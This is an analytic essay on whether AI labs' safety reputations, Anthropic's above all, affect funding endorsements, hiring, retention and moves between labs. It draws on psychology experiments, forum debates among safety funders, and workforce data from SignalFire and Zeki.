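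If AI labs follow the same pattern, safety-minded backers helped Anthropic most in 2021, when it had a team and no product, and help it little now. But there is a reason to doubt this. A biotechnology company's record gradually shows whether its drugs work, which is what investors want to know. An AI lab's record shows how good its models are, but not what the lab would do with a model that was both very dangerous and very profitable. Backers may therefore still matter to people who care about a lab's character, even if they no longer matter to people who care about its prospects.

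Founders may be more persuasive than funders. In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (2017), Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws randomly varied which facts investors saw about start-ups raising money. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founding team but not to the names of existing lead investors. Job seekers on AngelList did respond to investors' names, perhaps because they are less able than investors to judge a start-up.

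### Good works as an excuse

John List, who helped run the Street View experiment, also found evidence that good works can make employees behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) employed more than 1,500 people and found that 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the employer introduced a social-responsibility programme. Their earlier working paper reported a 20% increase among more than 3,000 workers. They explain the result by "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to do some harm elsewhere.

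This is hard to reconcile with the finding that workers sped up on nonprofit days. Both results could be true if most people work harder for a good cause and a minority take advantage of it. Average output could then rise along with misconduct.

At an AI lab, moral licensing might mean that researchers who think of themselves as the careful ones skip a tedious check. Ben Thompson's worry about Anthropic's faith in its own good intentions is a broader version of the same idea. List and Momeni's result supports it only slightly, because shirking on a short online job is easy and carries little risk. A researcher's colleagues may notice a skipped check, and may have joined the lab precisely because they care about such checks.

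### The hypocrisy penalty

A lab that preaches caution but behaves recklessly may suffer a hypocrisy penalty, meaning a worse reputation than if it had been just as reckless and never preached. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argued that the penalty is a response to false signals. People who condemn bad behaviour imply that they don't engage in it themselves, and others resent having believed them.

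The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies of why people dislike hypocrites. In the first, 619 people read stories about misconduct such as doping by an athlete or cheating in an exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they had no information about how that character behaved. In the second, condemning others improved a character's reputation more than claiming to behave well did. The Anthropic founders implicitly condemned OpenAI when they left over safety. If people judge companies as they judged these characters, that departure may have improved Anthropic's reputation more than any description of its own tests, and would make a later lapse more damaging.

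In the third study, participants thought less of someone who illegally downloaded music while condemning the practice than of someone who did it and lied about it. In the fourth, participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the last study, hypocrites who confessed to an unrelated but equally serious offence were not forgiven for their hypocrisy.

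In 2009 Wagner, Lutz and Weitz found that consumers saw more hypocrisy when a company's statement about social responsibility came before the conflicting behaviour than when it came afterwards. This is unfavourable for labs whose founders announced their concerns at the start. It also means that consumers may judge a careless company less harshly if it states its principles only after the careless behaviour.

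In *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Korschun and Troebs distinguished two ways a company can seem hypocritical, by deceiving people or merely by being inconsistent. The distinction matters for a lab that openly withdraws a promise and explains why. The lab should suffer very little if people object only to deception, but if they also object to inconsistency, its openness will reduce the damage without preventing it entirely.

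The honest hypocrites are a poor guide here because they never had an undeserved reputation to lose. A lab that recruits on a promise for several years before withdrawing it has already benefited from the promise, and those recruits can't get the years back. The closer equivalent would be a lab that warned candidates from the start that it would drop the promise if competitors pressed ahead. It could later drop the promise with much less embarrassment, but candidates would probably have valued it less.

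### Do the results apply to AI labs?

The percentages almost certainly don't carry over. Burbano's Mechanical Turk workers gave up about 2 cents, while an 11% discount on an AI researcher's pay could be more than many people earn in a year. But people who already have plenty of money can more easily afford to give up pay for something else they care about, so the discount might even be larger. Burbano cites some evidence for this among skilled workers. Better-qualified scientists were willing to give up more pay for the right to publish, and in separate research, top performers accepted less money to join new companies. These workers are far more like AI researchers than people paid 14 cents to label images are.

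Equity is a more serious obstacle to applying the pay experiments to AI labs. The workers in those experiments owned no part of the company, so they couldn't gain from its growth. A lab employee with shares may profit when the lab breaks a costly promise, if investors expect it to grow faster as a result. Employees who leave may also give up shares they haven't yet earned. Lab staff would therefore probably react less readily to a change in priorities than the experiments suggest. The effect of equity could weaken as employees sell their shares, because someone who is already rich can more easily afford to resign on principle.

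The good works in the experiments were also uncontroversial. Hardly anyone objects to helping a school charity, and the charity had no bearing on whether the data-entry job was harmful. AI safety is different because the danger comes from the lab's own product. A message about catastrophic risk might attract one engineer, strike another as hype, and persuade a third not to work on such systems at any salary. The average effect on recruitment could be close to zero even if each engineer reacted strongly, and the message would still change who works at the lab.

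Participants also had little information, usually a few sentences from a company they had never heard of. Such messages should matter less to a senior researcher with friends at the lab. Consistent with this, Burbano found in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* that news of charitable giving made gig workers feel closer to an employer, especially if they had previously felt distant from it. The experiments probably predict the reactions of new graduates and first-time users better than those of the specialists whom the labs most want to hire.

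## Endorsements given and withdrawn by funders and safety researchers

Safety-minded backers have often argued publicly, in grant announcements, blog posts and forum comments, about whether they were lending a lab their reputation. They were frequently replying to critics who knew them personally. These documents show what people thought they were giving and getting, but they can't show how many recruits an endorsement brought in.

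### A seat on OpenAI's board

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky was then engaged to Daniela Amodei, and they lived in a group house with her brother Dario, according to To Vima. Dario had joined OpenAI the year before, and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, a friend of Daniela's, often visited. Open Philanthropy disclosed the engagement and the shared house when it announced the grant. Karnofsky therefore knew OpenAI better than most funders would have, but an outsider could reasonably wonder whether he would ever have refused it funding.

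Ben Hoffman, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price of the seat was a bad sign. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's donors had pledged. He reasoned that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's visible support. He called the trade "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so people could also read it as ranking OpenAI above the other recipients.

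Open Philanthropy described the trade differently, writing in a passage Hoffman quoted that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", especially a chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

Several readers thought Hoffman was too cynical. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed a charity to vouch for it. Another couldn't think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he was worried about people new to the field a year later, who would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and assume that the funder approved of it. If the other safety groups on the list kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, newcomers would mistake their silence for consensus. This is a version of the problem of endorsers relying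 on each other, and it is worse here because the endorsers also relied on the same funder.

A third reader questioned the 3% figure because it counted pledges rather than money received. OpenAI's disclosures in 2024 supported this objection. Its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, so the grant was probably closer to a fifth of its donations. But Hoffman had already argued that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy had helped to expand an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous.

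Open Philanthropy's side later described what would have happened without the grant, based on messages from 2016 and a conversation with Karnofsky. On this account, OpenAI would probably have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm, or its first donors would have given more. It would almost certainly still have got started. Sam Altman had also been relaxed about the grant, and had invited Open Philanthropy to take part without pressing for the money.

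This is a fair defence against the charge that the grant created OpenAI. It is a weaker answer to Hoffman, because the easier the money was to replace, the more likely OpenAI valued something else about the funder. That might have been Karnofsky's advice, which Altman could have had without a grant or a board seat.

It is also hard to say what Open Philanthropy gained from the grant. According to the same account, Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but a director's influence is difficult to demonstrate. In a 2023 interview, Karnofsky called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world, and said the grant was neither one of Open Philanthropy's better ones nor one of its worse ones. He had left the board in 2021. In 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, who returned within days, and most of those who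 had voted to remove him lost their seats.

One forum commenter thought this was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made, but named implicit endorsement as its main possible harm. He thought the money was trivial compared with the work of the effective altruists who took jobs at OpenAI, and guessed that they had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. He added that most of them would have gone there without the grant. If the grant's endorsement accounted for a twentieth of that speedup, it would have brought powerful AI forward by nine days to two months. But nobody knows the real fraction, and the six-month to three-year estimate is one person's guess.

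### Money for Anthropic

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, declined an opportunity to invest in Anthropic. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans or helping with work that he thought would increase the danger. He also worried that owning shares would bias his opinions.

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, has accepted that this is a fair criticism of people like himself. He said that the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate, and that he had discussed the investment beforehand with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups. He went ahead because he believed the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he expects such donations to be most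 needed if AI advances quickly. He also admitted that he can't donate the proceeds of shares he hasn't been able to sell. Anthropic's stock market listing should eventually let him sell them, unless powerful AI arrives first.

Tallinn thought it plausible, though unclear, that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped Anthropic with its first recruits. This is about as close as the documents come to an insider's estimate of how much a backer's name helped. It fits awkwardly with his main defence, that venture capitalists would have supplied the same money, perhaps on better terms. If so, he and Dustin Moskovitz were useful mostly for their reputations. Tallinn's own explanation is that the founders didn't want investors who cared mainly about profit to shape the early strategy. Avoiding that influence is a real benefit unrelated to reputation.

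A critic asked Tallinn to publish his concerns about a company before he invested, so that engineers thinking of applying would know what to watch for. Publishing them would have made clear that his investment was not an endorsement, and he would have lost little by it if the founders really had no trouble finding investors. Tallinn agreed that signalling was a serious concern, but still didn't think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined to invest.

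Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, supplied $500 million of Anthropic's second funding round. When FTX collapsed, the lab's largest investor became the most notorious person in effective altruism. The collapse did Anthropic little financial damage. The lab had already received the money, the shares carried no votes, and FTX's bankruptcy estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. But anyone who had taken Bankman-Fried's support as evidence of Anthropic's good character could no longer rely on it, and perhaps had to ask how well the movement's other leading figures judged people.

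Anthropic's leaders have since distanced themselves from the effective altruism label much more than from the people in the movement. In 2025 Daniela Amodei said that she didn't identify with the term and that it seemed a bit outdated. By then her husband, Karnofsky, had joined Anthropic's staff. Nolan reported that most of the lab's early employees came from the safety community and many from effective altruism. The fraud was one good reason to avoid the label, and later political attacks on the movement were another.

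### Joining a lab to influence it

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set out the case for joining a lab more fully than anyone else. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he would help design Claude's character and the written constitution that describes it. He was still doing this work when Forethought, a research group, published its profile of him, *Joe Carlsmith*.

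Carlsmith thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in this. He believed that no lab had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and wrote that a wiser world would not allow any of these companies to continue. He joined Anthropic because he expected it to do more good than harm, although he was less sure of this than he would have liked. Labs can study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, show others how to test for it and strengthen calls for regulation, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He was wary of any argument that relied on the company doing them even if it crippled its business.

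He thought his decision depended on the effect of his own work, not on whether Anthropic was good overall. He knew people who worked on safety inside organisations that he considered more harmful, and he thought they were right to be there.

Carlsmith also addressed the objection that joining would signal too much approval and lead people to trust the company more than they should. He accepted that this was partly unavoidable, and published his doubts so that anyone interested could see how far his approval went. But he felt more comfortable at Anthropic than he would have at some competitors, so he thought people were right to draw some conclusion from his choice.

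Very few people will read thousands of words of qualifications. A researcher deciding whether to follow him might, but a new graduate or government official is more likely to learn only that a well-known safety thinker now works at Anthropic.

Influence over a lab may be an excellent reason for a researcher to join it, but the more that reason explains the decision, the less outsiders can learn about the lab from it. In the earlier example, an outsider who heard that a researcher had joined a lab raised their estimate that it was careful from 50% to 80%. If the researcher wants to improve whichever lab they join, and would join a careless one just as readily, the estimate should stay at 50%.

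Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, became safety adviser to Musk's lab xAI when it launched in 2023, for a salary of one dollar and no shares. Money can't explain that choice, so his support should be stronger evidence than a well-paid employee's. But he could have taken the role because he trusted xAI or because he thought it needed watching, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the appointment. Advisers also see less of a lab than its staff do, and managers can ignore them more easily.

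Carlsmith, by contrast, was going to receive shares. One reader asked why someone whose job was to evaluate Claude's constitution would accept a large financial stake in the model's success. Carlsmith had promised to arrange his life so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value, and admitted that some risk of bias would remain. Another reader thought the essay made a complete argument against working at Anthropic but drew the wrong conclusion, and suggested that he lobby for an international treaty instead. A more sympathetic reader hoped he would help outsiders work out how far to trust the company. He may be able to, since he negotiated the right to publish on AI without Anthropic's approval, except when writing specifically about his work there.

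Carlsmith was also adding to a concentration of talent that he considered a real problem. He noted that if most leading safety researchers work at one company, they may start to think alike, and others may become reluctant to criticise it. This would help the company's reputation even if none of those researchers praised it.

### Career advice and safety grades

80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that grew out of effective altruism, reaches more job seekers than individual researchers usually do. In 2024, critics asked it to remove OpenAI from its job board. It kept listing OpenAI's safety jobs, reasoning that they could be valuable whatever one thought of the company. In 2025 it was still recommending that talented engineers join Anthropic, which annoyed one forum writer who thought Anthropic's founders had sped up AI development from the beginning. The distinction between a good job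 and a good company is sensible, but a job board doesn't show it very clearly. A reader who sees a lab listed beside malaria charities may well assume that 80,000 Hours approves of both.

Safety grades are more explicit. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, and gave no company more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. That month SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored Anthropic's risk management at 35%, OpenAI's at 33% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. Anthropic came first in both, and a candidate with offers from all three labs might reasonably have counted that in its favour. But 35% is a low score, and the grades endorsed Anthropic only by comparison, so both organisations could rank it first and still consider it dangerous.

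Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, owned shares in Anthropic, the company to which the institute gave its highest mark. Favouritism is a less likely explanation for the mark because SaferAI produced a similar ranking and the institute's leaders soon attacked Anthropic in public.

### Accusations of broken trust

The most damaging accusation on the safety community's forums was that Anthropic had led early backers to believe it wouldn't advance the frontier, and then did. Moskovitz had the impression that the company was committed to building powerful models for research but not releasing anything better than its competitors had. The writer Gwern Branwen understood the same from a conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022. So did Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, according to a forum post that called Anthropic's leaders untrustworthy. In March 2024 Anthropic released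 Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said pushed the frontier.

Some employees replied that this had been a strategic priority and never an explicit promise. One critic considered explanations ranging from listeners hearing what they wanted to hear to an outright lie, and saw little need to choose between most of them. He argued that if Amodei could leave several intelligent people with major influence over the company reassured about something he hadn't promised, others should be slower to feel reassured by him.

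Carlsmith was more forgiving. He noted that Anthropic had made real sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, so its reluctance was probably genuine even though it didn't last. He saw benefiting from that reluctance as different from breaking a promise. He still thought the impression that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier had plausibly helped its credibility with safety-minded people and investors. The distinction may matter little to people who invested or took a job because of that impression.

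The long post also accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety policy, lobbying against strong regulation and using secret agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. It urged employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. One employee who had joined in 2021 had already done this, as he explained in reply to a different critical essay. He would quit if, for example, Anthropic severely or wilfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) or abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. He had also resolved not to count his pay or the donations he had pledged as reasons to stay. He thought that essay was one-sided and got many facts wrong, but said he lacked the time for a full rebuttal and that some of his reasons were confidential.

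His continued employment is therefore better evidence than most people's, because he had said what would make him leave. It would be stronger evidence if he had published the whole list. He was unwilling to, so an outsider who saw him stay after a controversy couldn't tell whether the lab had respected one of his conditions or he had never had a condition that applied.

### The break of November 2026

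By autumn 2026 the disagreement had spread well beyond the forums. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he called on researchers at every lab to demand different conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Carlsmith had named Hubinger as someone who was right to work there. Hubinger stayed although he agreed with a colleague who had left, which shows how little can be inferred from a researcher's decision to stay.

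In October somebody leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Safety advocates thought the bill was too weak, and Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wrote that Cimino had addressed details but missed the main objection, that Anthropic had circulated such a bill at all.

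Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, then published a list of nine things that made him ask what kind of company Anthropic was, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the revised RSP and the draft bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduced Amodei's reply. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the items better, defended its policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and considered four others ordinary business. He also listed choices that he said had improved safety at a commercial cost, including supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, aggressively filtering out biological questions, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

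Amodei was in effect treating these choices as costly signals, and some of them look like good signals. Mowshowitz agreed that the choices had been expensive, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. If he is right, a less sincere company in the same position might have made some of the same choices.

Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. This may well be true, but it makes the company's behaviour hard to interpret, because a lab that believes this and cares about safety will buy as many chips as it can, just like a lab that only wants to win. To tell the two apart, critics have to look for cases where staying at the frontier and being careful required different decisions.

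On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and wrote that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that CAIS also said Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

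The organisers acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals were in the same race. They singled out Anthropic, which is worth more than a trillion dollars, because it presents itself as the safety company and uses that reputation commercially and politically. Their response is an example of the hypocrisy penalty found in the psychology experiments.

Many of the signatories were not withdrawing support, because they had never given any. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, also have commercial reasons to want Anthropic's reputation to suffer. Hendrycks, whose organisation ran the campaign, had past ties to xAI. But people who disagree about nearly everything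 else are less likely to be copying one another, so their agreement is more informative.

Several people from the safety community signed, including Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Soares, the president of MIRI. Soares had doubts about Anthropic long before the statement, when Tallinn consulted him about investing. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, published as So8res (2026), he wrote that he was unsure whether it could be moral to build such a dangerous technology more safely than a competitor would. But he was confident that anyone who tried had a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seemed to make it necessary, and he thought Anthropic's leaders were failing by the standard of their own stated beliefs.

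Neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz appears among the prominent signatories on the statement's website, although several of those signatories came from Tallinn's institute. Their absence may reflect loyalty, disagreement with the wording or a financial interest in the share sale. Either man's signature would have been far more damaging than Pinker's, because both invested in Anthropic when it had no product and little to offer except its founders' word.

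On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan, "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." A company spokesperson answered that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre and had tried to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

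The share sale still raised more than $81 billion. Investors may not have heard of the statement, or may have decided it didn't affect the price. It may even have reassured some of them, because the signatories' main complaint was that Anthropic was trying too hard to win.

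## Data on hiring, retention and moves between labs

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, left for almost the same job at Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took the move as a sign that a lab's safety record might start to matter in recruitment. This was a reasonable guess from a handful of cases. A venture capital firm and a data company have since tracked far more people, and both found Anthropic ahead of its rivals, but neither asked people why they had moved.

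### Two-year retention

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated the share of each company's recruits who were still there after two years. This retention rate was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The analysis covered 2023 and 2024 and used LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always keep up to date. Profiles also don't show whether someone resigned or lost their job. Meta's figure is for the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI lab separately, so it is a poor guide to turnover among Meta's AI researchers.

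If people left at a steady pace, Anthropic lost about 11% of these recruits a year and OpenAI about 18%. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) reported yearly attrition of about 9% among engineers at twelve large technology companies. That figure includes long-serving engineers, who are probably less likely to leave than new ones, so Anthropic's rate looks good but not extraordinary.

SignalFire gives no sample sizes, but Anthropic's must have been small. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that the company grew from 85 to 300 employees in one year, apparently 2023. Anyone who had completed two years by the end of 2024 must have joined by the end of 2022, so the 80% figure is probably based on about 100 people. With a group that small, chance could move the figure by 8 points in either direction. Anthropic's 2-point lead over DeepMind could therefore be due to chance, but its 13-point lead over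 OpenAI is probably too large for that.

The near-tie with DeepMind weakens the case that Anthropic's retention comes from its reputation for safety, since DeepMind was better known for its science. But Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described reports that DeepMind was enforcing noncompete clauses that barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, on full pay. Some of them may have kept listing DeepMind as their employer after they stopped working there, and others may have decided that leaving wasn't worth the wait.

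SignalFire said Anthropic succeeded because it gave researchers autonomy, welcomed unconventional thinkers, offered flexible work and didn't push people into management. It also mentioned Claude's popularity with developers, but didn't mention safety.

### Moves between the labs

SignalFire also reported that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. It didn't explain how it calculated these ratios, but it said some of the gap was to be expected because DeepMind's team was larger, which suggests that it counted people without adjusting for lab size.

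Adjusting for lab size can make a big difference. Suppose 80 engineers leave a lab with 2,000 staff for a lab with 500, and 10 go the other way. The raw ratio is 8 to 1, but the large lab has lost 4% of its staff and the small lab 2%. An engineer at the large lab was therefore only twice as likely to switch.

Pasricha's headcounts allow a rough correction of SignalFire's 8-to-1 ratio for OpenAI. While Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 staff, OpenAI grew from 375 to 770, so it had between 2.6 and 4.4 times as many. If SignalFire counted the people who moved, an OpenAI employee was about two to three times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic employee was to move to OpenAI. The 11-to-1 ratio for DeepMind would shrink too, to about 2 to 1 if, for example, DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic.

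But the number of vacancies also matters. OpenAI added about 395 people in that period and Anthropic about 215, so an Anthropic employee who wanted to switch had more openings to apply for. Adjusting for this as well brings the ratio back up to between 3:1 and 6:1. The numbers are crude because they cover only one year and include staff who weren't engineers. They still suggest that engineers preferred Anthropic, though by less than the headline ratio implies.

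### Arrivals per departure

The more recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers. Zeki Data (2025) advertises its records as "the most accurate set of deep tech human capital intelligence data ever created", but they are proprietary, so outsiders can't check this. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported Zeki's August 2026 analysis of 20,900 people working in research or advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki excluded managers, executives, interns and customer-facing staff, and it may have missed some people because it relied on public information.

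| Company | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki, from Nolan) | Average yearly growth since 2022 (Zeki, from Nolan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 | Not reported |

Arrivals per departure, shown in the third column, rise when a lab hires faster, even if its staff are no more likely to stay, so the column doesn't show that OpenAI's researchers were four times as likely to leave as Anthropic's.

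If a lab hires R people for each one who leaves, it grows by R − 1 people per departure. Its yearly leaving rate, as a share of headcount at the start of the year, is therefore its growth rate divided by (R − 1). That rate is about 7% for Anthropic (152% ÷ 21) and about 21% for OpenAI (97% ÷ 4.7), so OpenAI's researchers were about three times as likely to leave.

If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic and still lost 21% of its staff, its ratio would have been about 8 instead of 5.7. Faster growth therefore accounts for only a small part of Anthropic's lead. These departure rates are only illustrative, because the growth figures are averages since 2022 and the ratios cover only 2025.

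The rates are roughly consistent with SignalFire's, which imply that Anthropic lost 11% a year and OpenAI 18%. Both sets of rates are based on public information about people's careers, so they may share some errors. But only an unusual error would make Anthropic look better than OpenAI in two different periods.

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) conflicts with these figures. It described Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as growing their engineering teams two to three times faster than they were losing engineers. If Anthropic hired only three engineers for each one who left, it would have had to lose 76% of its engineers a year to grow by 152%, which is impossible to reconcile with an 80% retention rate over two years. SignalFire defined engineers more broadly than Zeki did, but this can hardly explain the difference between 3 and 22 hires per departure. SignalFire's description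 was probably a loose summary of three quite different companies.

### DeepMind's loss of appeal to researchers

Fortune (2026) recalled that DeepMind once boasted that nobody ever left. According to Zeki, about 12 people joined DeepMind for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but by the third quarter of 2026 the ratio had fallen to about 2 to 1. DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26.

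A lab's ratio of hires to departures can fall because hiring slows, even if people leave at the same rate. A lab that loses 5% of its staff a year and grows by 55% has a ratio of 12 to 1. If it still loses 5% but hires only enough to grow by 5%, the ratio drops to 2 to 1. DeepMind probably did lose more people, judging by how many of its best-known researchers left in 2026, but slower hiring may explain some of the fall in its ratio.

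If two people joined DeepMind for each one who left, it gained more specialists in large language models and multimodal systems than it lost, although Nolan reported a net loss of expertise in these areas based on Zeki's findings. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. At that ratio, about 31 of them joined and 19 left for every 100 departures, though their share of the staff may have fallen.

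Similarly, 13 of the 29 people who wrote DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, have since left the company. That is about 11% a year, close to the rate implied by SignalFire's retention figure for DeepMind. The other 55% of them have stayed for five years since the paper came out, whereas SignalFire found that only about 52% of engineers at leading technology companies stay for four. The loss is serious because of who left, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work and joined Anthropic in June 2026.

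DeepMind is still a useful comparison because it had a different kind of reputation, as a place where scientists could work on long-term questions and publish what they found. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the lab's hiring had worsened as it tightened these rules. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold2 authors to other projects, some related to Gemini.

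A former engineer told Nolan that people hired before 2023 had expected to work in a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Their frustration fits the shared-mission model. A lab that recruited people by emphasizing safety and then put products first might lose its early staff in the same way.

The publication rules can't be the whole explanation, though. The ratio had been about 12 to 1 almost two years before anyone reported the rules, and Zeki's published figures don't show when in between it fell. The destinations don't fit the explanation well either. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. All three compete to sell AI products, so they are odd choices for someone who mainly wants to do open-ended science. The remaining 40% may fit better, since they include people like David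 Silver, who left after nearly 13 years to found a start-up. Current and former staff also blamed the departures on low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public.

### Shares, pay and better products

Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares at the offer price, or roughly $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The average is misleading because early staff own far more than recent recruits, and at least 400 early hires had holdings worth $100 million or more. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and will be able to sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic's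 IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (2026), some staff may have to wait years to sell the rest, which gives them a strong reason to stay.

Pay at Anthropic is also very high. Kabir (2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*) calculated from the prospectus that the company spends an average of $106,920 per employee each month, or almost $1.3 million a year. Some employees may still be accepting less than they could earn elsewhere, which would be consistent with the shared-mission model.

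The prospect of valuable shares explains moves to Anthropic from Google DeepMind better than moves from OpenAI. An engineer who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic exchanged shares in a huge public company for shares in a small private one that might multiply in value. OpenAI's staff already had shares of that kind. Nolan reported in 2025 that some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year, and that OpenAI had offered people retention bonuses of over $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more to stop them joining a start-up. Money would explain why engineers preferred Anthropic to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 only if they expected Anthropic's shares to grow faster. Some may have, but Anthropic was smaller and had raised less money, so faster growth was far from obvious. The moves from OpenAI are therefore better evidence for Anthropic's reputation than the moves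 from DeepMind are.

Claude's success also came too late to attract the people in SignalFire's two-year group, who joined when Anthropic had little or nothing to sell. Its success may have helped to keep them, but it is a much better explanation for why people joined in 2025, when developers liked Claude and Anthropic was advertising its latest model as the world's best at coding.

Meta's recruitment campaign seems to offer only weak evidence about whether money alone is enough to attract employees. In July 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Big Technology podcast that many of the company's employees had turned down offers from Meta. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a count of the offers or refusals. An employee might also have refused a very large offer for purely financial reasons, correctly expecting Anthropic's shares to rise sharply.

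Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that several prized recruits who had accepted Meta's offers soon left, some of them for OpenAI. Kabir mentions a researcher who left in September 2026, a year after Meta had reportedly offered a package worth more than $1 billion. Even offers that large evidently do little to keep people. Those who left didn't necessarily go to a safer lab. Researchers told Axios they also care about computing power, influence over what their lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach.

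A safety mission doesn't guarantee that people will stay, either. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is named for its mission, but its chief executive left for Meta in 2025.

### Recruits who come for the money

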